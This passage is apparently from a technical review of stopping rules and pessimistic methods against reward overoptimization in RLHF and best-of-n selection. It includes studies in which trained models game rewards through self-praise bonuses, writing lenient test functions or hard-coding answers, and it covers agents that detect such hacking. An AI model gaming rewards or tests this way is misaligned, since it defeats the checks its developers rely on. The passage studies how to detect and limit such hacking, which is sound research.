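Even with the ideal n, best-of-n can fall short by an amount of order δ^(2/3), which is larger than δ when δ is small. Huang and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which penalizes χ² directly. The policy that maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times (half of) χ² has the form

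π(a) = π₀(a) · max(0, (r̂(a) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm estimates λ from n sampled answers. It then accepts or rejects sampled answers at random so that the one it returns follows this distribution approximately.

For example, suppose four answers are equally likely under π₀ and have proxy rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. With β = 0.5, their new probabilities are 47%, 37%, 17% and 0. With β = 0.1, they are 75%, 25%, 0 and 0. The probabilities grow linearly with the proxy reward, whereas tilting makes them grow exponentially.

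With β of order δ/√C, the shortfall is at most a constant times √C · δ, which matches the lower bound. If C = 100, δ = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is about 0.1, compared with about 0.2 for best-of-n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Once the algorithm has drawn enough samples, the guarantee holds however many more it draws. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a similar penalty during training, and Huang and colleagues cite it for the finding that a KL penalty can fail to achieve this guarantee whatever its weight.

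The right β again depends on δ and C, which are usually unknown. Huang and colleagues reported results for the best β they tried. They compared the pessimistic algorithm with best-of-8,192 on school mathematics problems, using a small language model and several reward models. With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 12.4%. Many differences on other tasks were not statistically significant. The results support the idea that a χ² penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether a measured δ can be used to set the penalty.

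The advantage also depends on how one measures error and success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal if error is how often r̂ and r rank two reference outputs differently and success is the win rate. Under these measures, the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse than an alternative the paper proposes. Too large an n still causes overoptimization. A small ranking error gives no guarantee about the average true reward, so ranking error cannot replace δ in the stopping rule.

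### Pessimistic rewards and the lack of a direct test

Most practical methods apply pessimism to individual outputs rather than whole policies. They lower the reward where the reward model is uncertain and then optimize as usual. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a formula for the adjusted reward. If the possible values of an output's reward have a known distribution and the KL penalty has weight β, the pessimistic reward is

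−β · log(average of exp(−r/β)).

For a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, this equals m − v/(2β). If t = 1/β is the optimization strength, the deduction is tv/2, so stronger optimization requires more pessimism. With v = 0.25, the deduction is 0.125 at t = 1 and 1.25 at t = 10.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also reduces rewards where either the reward model or the human preferences are uncertain. These methods can distinguish a doubtful output from a reliable one, which a single δ can't do. But if the uncertainty is estimated from disagreement between reward models, the estimate misses errors that all the models share. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also warns that too much pessimism can underrate good policies so much that training excludes them.

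No one appears to have published a test of a discrepancy or balancing rule for deciding how far to optimize a policy against a learned reward. Recent work on the discrepancy principle addresses other problems. *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* (2026) extends Celisse and Wahl's smoothed version, and *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* (2026) applies the principle to stochastic gradient descent. In both papers the algorithm fits data, so a residual exists.

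Among the closest existing methods for rewards, only the angle-based rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* relies on a known bound on the reward error. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops training when a detector finds signs of reward hacking. With a seven-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge, this gave better results than training with a KL penalty. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) tune best-of-n with examples whose true rewards they know.

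## Has a rule based on a known error bound been tested?

The angle-based rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* is the closest existing rule to a discrepancy principle for rewards. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues proposed it and tested it in thousands of small simulated environments.

### Policies as points in a polytope

The paper studies agents that repeatedly observe a state, take an action, receive a reward and move to a new state. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted by a factor γ per step. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of occupancy times reward over all pairs of state and action.

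The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a flat-faced and usually many-dimensional solid. Each reward corresponds to a direction in the space containing the polytope, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. Only the part of the direction that lies within the polytope's own dimensions affects how policies are ranked, so the paper projects rewards onto those dimensions before measuring angles. The angle between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way.

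The simplest interesting case is a polytope that is a square. Suppose a system answers two equally common questions, each with either a long or a short answer. Let p be the probability of a long answer to question 1, and q the probability of a long answer to question 2. The proxy reward is higher for the long answer by 1 on question 1 and by 0.4 on question 2, so it increases fastest in the direction (1, 0.4).

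Steepest ascent starts at the centre, (0.5, 0.5), and moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches the side of the square at (1, 0.7). Any true reward at less than 90° to the proxy must rise along this stretch. Since p cannot exceed 1, the path then turns and runs along the side to (1, 1). It no longer points in the proxy's direction, so the true reward may fall.

The table shows two possible true rewards. Both favour the long answer by 1 on question 1, but they differ on question 2. The last three columns give the average true reward relative to always answering briefly.

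| Long answer to question 2 | Angle to proxy | Start | Turn | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse by 0.1 | 27.5° | 0.225 | 0.465 | 0.450 |
| Better by 0.8 | 16.9° | 0.450 | 0.780 | 0.900 |

After a turn, the true reward can fall only if its angle to the proxy exceeds the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the boundary, which is 21.8° here. In larger problems the path turns many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove that under steepest ascent the proxy gain per unit of movement never increases from one segment to the next, so the risk that the true reward falls grows as optimization continues.

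### When the next step could do harm

Let θ be an upper bound on the angle between the true and the proxy reward, and let ‖r̂‖ be the length of the projected proxy reward. The rule stops at the first policy πᵢ for which

(Ĵ(πᵢ₊₁) − Ĵ(πᵢ)) / d(πᵢ, πᵢ₊₁) < sin θ · ‖r̂‖,

where Ĵ is the expected proxy reward and d is the distance between the two occupancy measures. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the other way round, but its theorem and corollary give this version.)

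The sine comes from adding two angles. If the next step makes an angle α with the proxy, it raises the proxy reward by cos α · ‖r̂‖ per unit of movement. The true reward may lie up to θ from the proxy on the side away from the step, so its angle to the step can be as large as α + θ. The step cannot lower any true reward within the bound if this sum is at most 90°, but it lowers at least one if the sum is larger. The limiting case is α = 90° − θ, where cos α equals sin θ.

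For θ = 30°, sin θ is one half, so the rule stops when a unit of movement raises the proxy less than half as much as it would in the proxy's own direction. This happens when the step makes an angle of more than 60° with that direction.

In the example with two questions, movement along the side gains only 0.4/√1.16 ≈ 0.37 of the full length, so the rule stops at the turn. The turn is the best point on the path if the long answer to question 2 is slightly worse. If the long answer is much better, stopping there loses 0.12, or 27% of the possible improvement.

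The theorem applies to any two policies, whichever algorithm produced them. So if every step on a path passes the test, no true reward within the bound ever falls along that path. According to the corollary, if the proxy gain per unit of movement also keeps falling, the rule picks the policy on the path with the highest worst-case true reward. This second claim isn't quite exact. In an example with three equally common questions, where the proxy favours the long answer by 1, 0.6 and 0.5 and θ = 25°, the rule stops when the probability of a long answer to the third question is 92%, but going on to 100% would raise the worst-case gain by about 1%. The rule stops because the next step would lower some possible true reward, but that reward isn't the one that has gained least so far.

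### Comparison with the discrepancy principle

Morozov's rule stops when error alone could account for the residual, and the angle rule stops when error alone could account for the remaining proxy gain. Their proofs are also similar. As long as the residual exceeds 2δ, Landweber iteration gets closer to the true x, whatever it is. Each step that the angle rule allows is safe for every true reward within θ of the proxy.

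However, the discrepancy principle uses a residual that contains measurements of x, so it runs longer when x has more fine detail. The angle rule uses no data about the true reward. Both sides of its inequality depend only on the proxy, the environment and θ, so a developer could calculate the stopping point before observing any true reward. That point is the same whether the long answer to question 2 is slightly worse or much better.

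The rule also has no protection against a wrong θ. With θ = 20° in the example, the threshold falls to 0.34, below the gain of 0.37 along the side. The rule then continues to the corner, and the true reward falls if the long answer to question 2 is slightly worse. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if θ is below the actual angle, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. A θ that is too large is safe but makes the rule stop sooner.

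### The experiments

Karwowski and colleagues first measured how common overoptimization is. They used four families of environments:

- square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, where the agent walks towards terminal corners;
- grids with a cliff along the bottom row, where the agent may slip and fall;
- environments with 2 to 512 states and random transitions between them;
- trees in which each action leads to a different branch.

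For each environment, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to get ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They then optimized each proxy with increasing strength, using two methods. One adds a bonus for randomness to the reward and gradually reduces the bonus. The other chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their long-run value. In a one-step problem, both methods produce the tilted policy with a uniform reference policy.

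The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. In a separate set of runs, the fall tended to be larger for proxies farther from the true reward (a correlation of 0.29), and the peak came later for closer ones. The number of states made no significant difference.

With the stopping rule, the true reward never fell after its peak. This result mainly confirms the theorem, because the threshold in these tests came from the actual angle between the two rewards, which a developer would not know. The amount of true reward lost by stopping early is more informative, since the theorem does not predict it. The table gives this loss as a percentage, with both values where the two optimization methods differ.

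| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grid with rewards at the corners | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

The table leaves out 320 data points for which the implementation failed numerically. The losses varied widely within each family. In the random environments, the agent typically lost almost no reward under the rule but occasionally lost nearly all of it. Some losses were negative, down to −62%, meaning that the agent got more true reward by stopping than it would have from full optimization.

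Even when overoptimization occurred, stopping often did more harm than good. Among the runs in which the true reward would have fallen, a fitted line gives a loss from stopping of 39% for very small falls and zero for falls of about 0.21, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The line explains only 23% of the variation, but it suggests that the rule helps mainly against large falls. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule for cases where avoiding overoptimization is essential.

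They also prove an upper limit on the loss, but it can be very loose. In the example with two questions, if the long answer to question 2 is much better, the limit is 0.64 for a true reward of length 1, while the actual loss is 0.13.

### Does the rule stop too early to be useful?

One critic of the paper expects the rule to stop so early that it is useless, and gives an example from the video game Super Mario. Suppose the proxy gives a point for every unit that Mario moves to the right. An agent that presses buttons at random stays near the start and never reaches the first pit. As the agent learns to move right, it falls into the pit more often, so early optimization also improves a reward for falling into pits. With more optimization, the agent learns to jump over the pit, which lowers that reward. If the rule has to prevent a drop in every reward that early optimization improves, it must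 stop before the agent learns to clear the first pit.

The reply is that the rule protects only rewards within an angle θ of the proxy, and a suitable bound excludes rewards that strongly oppose the proxy, such as the one for falling into pits. The critic also considers how the first changes to a policy affect each reward, while the paper measures the angle between the rewards in the space of occupancy measures.

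The reply answers the Mario example, but rewards inside the bound can still force a very early stop. Suppose there are ten equally common questions and θ = 30°. The proxy reward is higher for the long answer than for the short one, by 10 on one question and by 1 on each of the other nine. Steepest ascent learns the long answer to the first question while the probability of a long answer to each of the others rises only from 50% to 55%. Further movement would then raise the proxy by only 0.29 of its full length per unit, so the rule stops with 57% of the possible proxy gain. Stopping there is justified, because a true reward that matches the proxy on the first question but is higher for the short answer by 0.7 on each of the other nine is only 29° away from the proxy.

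The rule does much better if no question dominates. It reaches 87% of the possible proxy gain at the same θ when there are very many questions and the proxy preferences are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The number of questions therefore matters less than whether a few of them account for most of the proxy's length. This may help explain the large losses in the cliff environments, where the penalties for cliff cells are up to five times those for other cells.

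For language models, calculating the rule's inputs is a more basic obstacle. If a state is the text so far and an action is the next token, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible states after ten tokens. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating occupancy measures from sample runs of the policy, but expect this to be resource-intensive and noisy. Even in their experiments, they could not follow steepest ascent exactly in the larger environments.

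### Collecting more reward data when the rule fires

When the stopping rule triggers, the developer could collect better reward data instead of ending the optimization. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure for this that begins with a random proxy and a bound θ of 90°. Whenever the next step could lower a possible true reward, the procedure queries an oracle, such as a panel of experts, for a more accurate proxy and a smaller θ. It repeats the query until the step is safe, then continues optimizing.

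The procedure provably ends at the best policy for the true reward after finitely many requests, if the oracle's bounds are always valid and shrink towards zero. The number of requests is finite because the polytope has finitely many faces. Once the proxy is close enough to the true reward, the two agree well enough on every face that no step can lower the true reward.

In the example with two questions, the rule would stop the optimization at (1, 0.7), just when the preference on question 2 starts to matter. Suppose people then give new judgements that favour the long answer on question 2 by about 0.75, with a remaining angle of at most 5°. Movement along the side then gains 0.6 of the new proxy's length, well above sin 5° ≈ 0.09, so the optimization can continue to the corner. If the new judgements favour the short answer instead, the path turns back towards lower values of q.

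This version uses data about the true reward, just as the discrepancy principle uses data about x, and it requests reward data only when they could change the next step. The paper does not test it in experiments. Its proof assumes that the oracle supplies a valid bound with every new proxy, so the problem of finding θ remains.

### Measuring the angle under a reference policy

Wentworth's objection implies that θ is hard to measure, because it depends on behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a quantity that can be measured from the reference policy's data, the correlation ρ between the proxy and true rewards over the states and actions that this policy visits. They require only that ρ be positive, and the two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. In their traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good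 proxy for short commutes as long as people drive in the usual way.

A correlation is the cosine of an angle in which each state and action counts as often as the reference policy visits it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and maximize the proxy reward minus

σ√(1 − ρ²) · √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy and χ² measures how far the occupancy measure has moved. This is close to the penalty in the pessimistic stopping rule described earlier. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in the training of a language model, penalties on occupancy measures led to a higher true reward than the usual penalties on action probabilities. A χ² penalty was also less sensitive to its weight than a KL penalty.

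Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead maximize the worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation to the proxy. With both rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and G as the gain in average proxy reward, they guarantee an improvement in true reward of at least

ρG − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²).

This formula has the same geometry as the angle rule. The square root of χ² is the length of the movement away from the reference policy, G is the component of that movement along the proxy, and √(χ² − G²) is the component perpendicular to the proxy. With ρ = cos θ, the guarantee is G cos θ − √(χ² − G²) sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues had derived an equivalent objective with equal weights, to find the policy with the best worst case anywhere in the polytope instead of along one path.

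Separating the two components makes the guarantee much stronger. For best-of-8 with normally distributed proxy rewards and an angle of 30°, G is 1.42 and χ² is 3.27, so the formula guarantees a gain of 0.68 standard deviations of true reward. Subtracting √(1 − ρ²) · √χ² from ρG instead would guarantee only 0.33.

Liu and colleagues tested their method in five environments, including language-model training with a 70-million-parameter model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. Its worst-case rewards were better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and its true rewards were similar. But the method trains a policy from start to finish and does not determine when to stop.

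Estimating how far a policy had moved was difficult in practice. Both methods train a separate network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method had trained this network too little, so its policies still entered situations that the reference policy never visited. Longer training reduced these visits, but in two environments the team could not rule out that the network was missing rare events.

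The correlation is still a guess. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case reward. Their choices ranged from 0.9 for glucose control to 0.3 for traffic, which correspond to angles of 26° and 73°. For the language model they chose 0.4, or 66°. At that angle, the stopping rule would stop the optimization once the proxy gain per unit of movement fell below 92% of its maximum. To continue past that point, a developer would need evidence for a smaller angle.

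## How well do stopping rules work when the true reward can be sampled?

A developer who can obtain true rewards for some outputs, for instance from expert judges, does not need a bound on the reward error. The developer can evaluate the policy periodically and stop when its true reward starts to fall. This resembles stopping on a validation set in regression, but it takes more labeling, because each new policy produces new outputs that need new labels, while a regression validation set can be reused for every iterate.

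### The shape of the curve

Collecting enough human labels to plot the whole curve of true reward against optimization strength is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true or "gold" reward. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences and optimized policies against them. Two simple functions of the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy fitted the gold reward well. Setting their derivatives to zero gives the best stopping points.

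| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward gained | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Best d | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the best d | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain is gone at | 2 times the best d | 2.7 times the best d |

Both curves are flat near the top, so missing the best d by 20% in either direction loses 4% of the peak gain for best-of-n and about 2% for reinforcement learning. For larger errors, stopping too late loses more than stopping too early. Stopping at half the best d loses 25% of the peak gain for best-of-n and 15% for reinforcement learning, while stopping at twice the best d loses 100% and 39%.

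Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The coefficients change smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, α stays nearly constant while β falls as the reward model grows, so the gold reward peaks higher and at a larger KL divergence. More preference data also raised the gold reward, though the trend was less regular, and below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

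A KL penalty did not improve the best attainable gold reward. It raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but the gold reward depended only on the divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The reference resets of Ackermann and colleagues, described earlier, reached a higher gold reward than any fixed penalty they tried. KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing methods, since reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same effect.

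Measuring the true reward close to its peak is much safer than fitting α and β early and extrapolating, because small measurement errors can move the predicted peak a long way. Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, so the true reward peaks at d = 2. A developer measures it at d = 0.5 and d = 1, where it is 0.44 and 0.75. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, scoring 1,100 outputs at each point gives a standard error of 0.03. If the first measurement is 0.03 too low and the second 0.03 too high, the fitted curve peaks near d = 6.1, where the true reward is −3.1.

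*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured the height of the peak as the number of comparisons M varied from 600 to 300,000, using the gold reward to choose the best n for each proxy. The peak gain followed the square root of log M, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range. The square root explained 99.2% of the variation and log M itself explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL divergence for reward models that generate their judgements as text, but does not fit a law to the scores.

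### When is there only one peak?

Stopping at the first downturn is safe only if the true reward does not recover later. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem to this effect for best-of-n and similar methods. They argue that if the true reward is bounded, its average either moves in only one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point.

The theorem is too general as stated. Rank the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward, and suppose that the true reward is 1 between the 90th and 95th percentiles and in the top 0.01%, and 0 everywhere else. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

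0.95ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ + 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

It rises to 0.26 at n = 13, falls to 0.014 near n = 124, and rises again to 0.63 by n = 10,000. The published proof applies a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

The conclusion does hold under a stronger assumption, namely that the true reward, averaged over outputs with the same proxy percentile, rises to a single peak and then falls. Such a function crosses any given level at most twice, first upwards and then downwards. The best-of-n distributions have a property called total positivity, which means that averaging over them cannot add crossings. The average true reward therefore crosses each level at most twice as n grows, in the same order, and cannot have a second peak. The same argument covers the tilted policy. (The counterexample and this repair are derived here, not taken from the paper.)

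Real reward models may not satisfy this assumption. In some of their experiments, Khalaf and colleagues saw the true reward fall or stay flat over low and middle values of n and then rise suddenly, a pattern they call "reward grokking". A rule that stops at the first decline would miss this recovery.

### Calibrating best-of-n with true scores

HedgeTune, the procedure that Khalaf and colleagues propose, finds the turning point from a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It converts each proxy score into a percentile u between 0 and 1. Since best-of-n gives percentile u the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the average true reward stops changing where

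∫ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

with r(u) the true reward at percentile u. HedgeTune replaces the integral with a sum over the scored outputs, solves for n numerically and rounds the result.

In their illustration, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile. The equation then gives n = √(12 · 13) ≈ 12.5. With the highest possible reward scaled to 1, the average reward is 0.19 for n = 1, 0.68 for n = 12 or 13, and 0.32 for n = 80.

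HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λr̂). A small λ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a large λ approaches ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed n, HedgeTune looks for the λ at which a small increase no longer changes the average true reward. The one-peak theorem does not cover soft best-of-n, and Khalaf and colleagues report numerical instability.

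They tested these ideas in two settings. In the first, a language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and the proxy matched the true reward except among the top-scoring summaries, whose ranking they reversed. When they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards.

The second, more realistic setting used small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences of a gold reward model, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong. The proxies were applied to 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. Overoptimization was more pronounced with wrong labels and with fewer preferences. In some runs the true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was not to optimize. Tuning λ reached the same peak true reward as tuning n and kept it nearly flat beyond the peak. This evaluation used about ten million gold scores,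 far more than human judges could supply.

A developer with fewer labels should choose carefully which outputs to label. HedgeTune reweights outputs of the reference policy, which amplifies noise as it does in the pessimistic rule. With M scored outputs whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the estimated reward of best-of-n has a standard error of roughly σ · √(n²/((2n − 1)M)). At n = 1,000, reducing this to 0.03σ would take about 556,000 labels. Labelling only the outputs that best-of-1,000 selects would take about 1,100, although the model would have to generate 1.1 million answers. Reweighting gives estimates for every n at once, but labelling the selected outputs is much cheaper if labels cost more than samples.

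### A test on robots

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-n on a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and instructions. At each decision, the model proposes up to 75 short action sequences, and a physics simulator predicts the result of each and scores it for safety and progress. The team introduced errors into the simulator, either by adding noise of about 10 cm to predicted object positions or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They ran each of 60 test cases ten times.

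On average, more samples still helped. The share of tasks that the robot completed safely rose from 43.8% with one sample to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. But the robot did much worse on some tasks. With noisy positions, for example, it safely handed over a soda can in 5 of 10 episodes at n = 5 but in only 1 of 10 at n = 75. Khattar and colleagues picked such cases to illustrate the effect, and ten episodes give only a rough estimate.

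Softer selection helped modestly. The table compares ordinary best-of-75 with the most successful soft setting that the team highlights for each error.

| Simulator error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

With 600 episodes per figure, each difference has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points if the episodes are independent. The best softness also differed between the three errors, and the team compared the settings on the same cases they report, so a developer who had to choose one setting in advance could expect a smaller gain.

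### Stopping after repeated declines

A developer can save checkpoints during training and return to the best one later. Evaluations then help the developer choose a checkpoint and decide when further training would waste computing time. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second decision for companies that run many training jobs on shared hardware. It ends a job when the score on a downstream evaluation has fallen twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint.

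EvalStop was tested only in a simulation of 200 jobs, 80% of which optimized a learned reward. In 60% of these reward-optimizing runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell by 0.1 to 0.3. In the rest it kept rising, apart from noise. With an evaluation after every 15% of training, EvalStop caught 99.3% of the overoptimizing runs, and 98.3% of its stops were correct. It wrongly stopped 1.5% of the other jobs. Those jobs appear to include kinds of training in which overoptimization never occurs, because a rule that stops every reward-optimizing run has a false-stop rate of only 64.5%, rather than 100%. Among healthy reward-optimizing runs alone, EvalStop's rate would be about 2.3%.

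Noisier evaluations made the rule less reliable, as a separate set of simulations showed.

| Standard deviation of evaluation noise | Overoptimizing runs caught | Stops that were correct | Other jobs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 88.9% | 91.3% | 7.2% |
| 0.12 | 69.6% | 81.1% | 14.0% |

Waiting for two declines after the peak also takes time, so the rule saved only 9.9% of the planned computing time. Evaluating after every 5% of training raised the saving to 24%, and evaluating after every 30% reduced it to less than 1%. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is on records of real training runs.

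Real runs may also contain flat stretches, which the simulated curves largely lack. If the scores on a flat stretch differ only by independent noise, any three consecutive scores have a one in six chance of being in descending order, however small the noise. The chance of seeing two declines in a row at least once is about 52% over six evaluations and 97% over twenty. Evaluating more often would therefore cause more false alarms on a flat stretch.

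Comparing each decline with its standard error would avoid this, but the run would stop later. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4 in the formula for reinforcement learning, so the peak gain is 1.79. If each evaluation has a standard error of 0.03, two standard errors of the difference between two evaluations is about 0.085. The true reward has fallen by this much once d is about 32% beyond its best value. In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so the run would last about a third longer than necessary. The developer could still go back to an earlier checkpoint.

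### Dating the onset of reward hacking

A developer could watch the gap between proxy and true reward instead of waiting for the true reward to fall. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment where this gap is known. The clean reward is a language model's score of each answer against written criteria. The proxy reward adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a particular feature, such as self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight such settings, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six.

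They date the onset to the first step at which two smoothed measurements both exceed their thresholds: the average gap between proxy and clean reward, and the frequency of the feature among the highest-scoring answers. They try twelve pairs of thresholds and take the most frequent onset. The table gives these dates, their range over all twelve pairs, and the estimates of a detector discussed below.

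| Bonus for | Training task | Onset step | Range | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Health | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| Certain words | Health | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Answer format | Instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

The onset came earlier when the rewarded feature was more common in good answers at the start of training. The onset was usually sharp, but for answer format its range spans 142 steps, so even complete knowledge of the clean reward does not always identify the onset precisely.

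The detector is a language-model agent that reads the training records, including the proxy scores, without seeing the clean reward or knowing which feature earns the bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the feature and narrows down when it spread. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, and each run cost about 5 cents. Two simpler monitors that judged each sampled step separately both missed three of the six onsets. The agent worked on finished runs, so it could use later answers to recognize an earlier change. All six runs contained hacking, so the test does not measure the agent's false-alarm rate.

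The right time to stop is also not necessarily when hacking begins. In the earlier example with independent, normally distributed errors, the gap between proxy and true reward grew without limit while the true reward kept rising. Of the three models that learned to exploit a bonus on health questions, two still scored higher on a health benchmark after training (44.4 and 43.2) than before (42.8), while the third fell to 36.1. A model trained without a bonus scored 47.4.

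### Predicting the onset before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset of cheating before a run begins. They define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheat. They collected 325 training runs on programming problems, which took about 9,000 hours of GPU time. In most of the runs, the model could pass by writing its own lenient test function, and in the rest by hard-coding the answers to visible examples.

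The simulator represents each programming problem by the probabilities of correct, cheating and other answers. At each step, it samples answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities for all problems based on which answers earned rewards. It estimates the strength of these effects from real runs.

In the main test, the simulator was fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used to predict the onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight other training set-ups. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same set-up. Both methods had zero error for one set-up with a low learning rate, apparently because most runs never reached the threshold. Excluding that set-up, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. A cautious developer would care most about the step that 80% of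 runs pass without reaching the onset, and the simulator predicted that step only slightly better than the five real runs did.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and a single large run about 49, so the simulator saves compute once it replaces three large runs. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four orders for presenting the problems. In real training, hacking began on average 96.6% later with these orders than with four standard ones.

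Like fixing the number of Landweber steps in advance, the method cannot respond to what happens in a particular run. It also requires earlier runs on the same problems and a reliable way of recognizing the cheating, so it doesn't protect against an unfamiliar loophole. By the time half of the answers involve cheating, the share of correct answers may have been falling for a while.

### What true labels buy

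Suppose a developer evaluates several checkpoints directly and keeps the one with the highest measured average reward. If every measured average is within ε of the true one, the chosen checkpoint's true reward is at most 2ε below that of the best of them. This guarantee holds for any reward model, training method and number of peaks, and it involves no noise amplification.

A few checkpoints are enough because the curve is flat near its peak. If each checkpoint has 1.5 times the d of the previous one, seven cover the range from d = 1 to d = 11. If the curve has the shape that Gao and colleagues found and peaks within this range, the best of the seven is within 4% of the peak gain. With 1,100 labels per checkpoint and rewards of standard deviation 1, there is a 98% chance that all seven measurements are within three standard errors of the true values, so ε = 0.09. In that case, the selected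 checkpoint's true reward is at most 0.18 below that of the best of the seven. This takes 7,700 labels in total.

The pessimistic rule needs labels only once, on outputs of the reference policy, and can set the stopping point before training begins. But in the earlier best-of-n example with δ = 0.3, its error bound at n = 16 was 0.86, so its guarantee allowed a loss of up to 1.72. The bound has to cover every error compatible with δ, whereas fresh labels measure the outputs that the optimized policy produces. For the same number of labels, fresh ones are therefore much more informative about whether to continue.

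Developers can also use fresh labels to improve the reward model instead of to decide when to stop optimizing. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times at equal intervals raises the gold reward by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same and the distances covered between retrainings add up to d. With the best d for each k, both the distance and the peak gain are k times as large. They expect the formula to fail for large k, and they did not test it.

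### When the evaluation is also a proxy

In all these studies, the "true" reward is a reward model, a benchmark or a simulation. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out the mismatch between labels and what people want.

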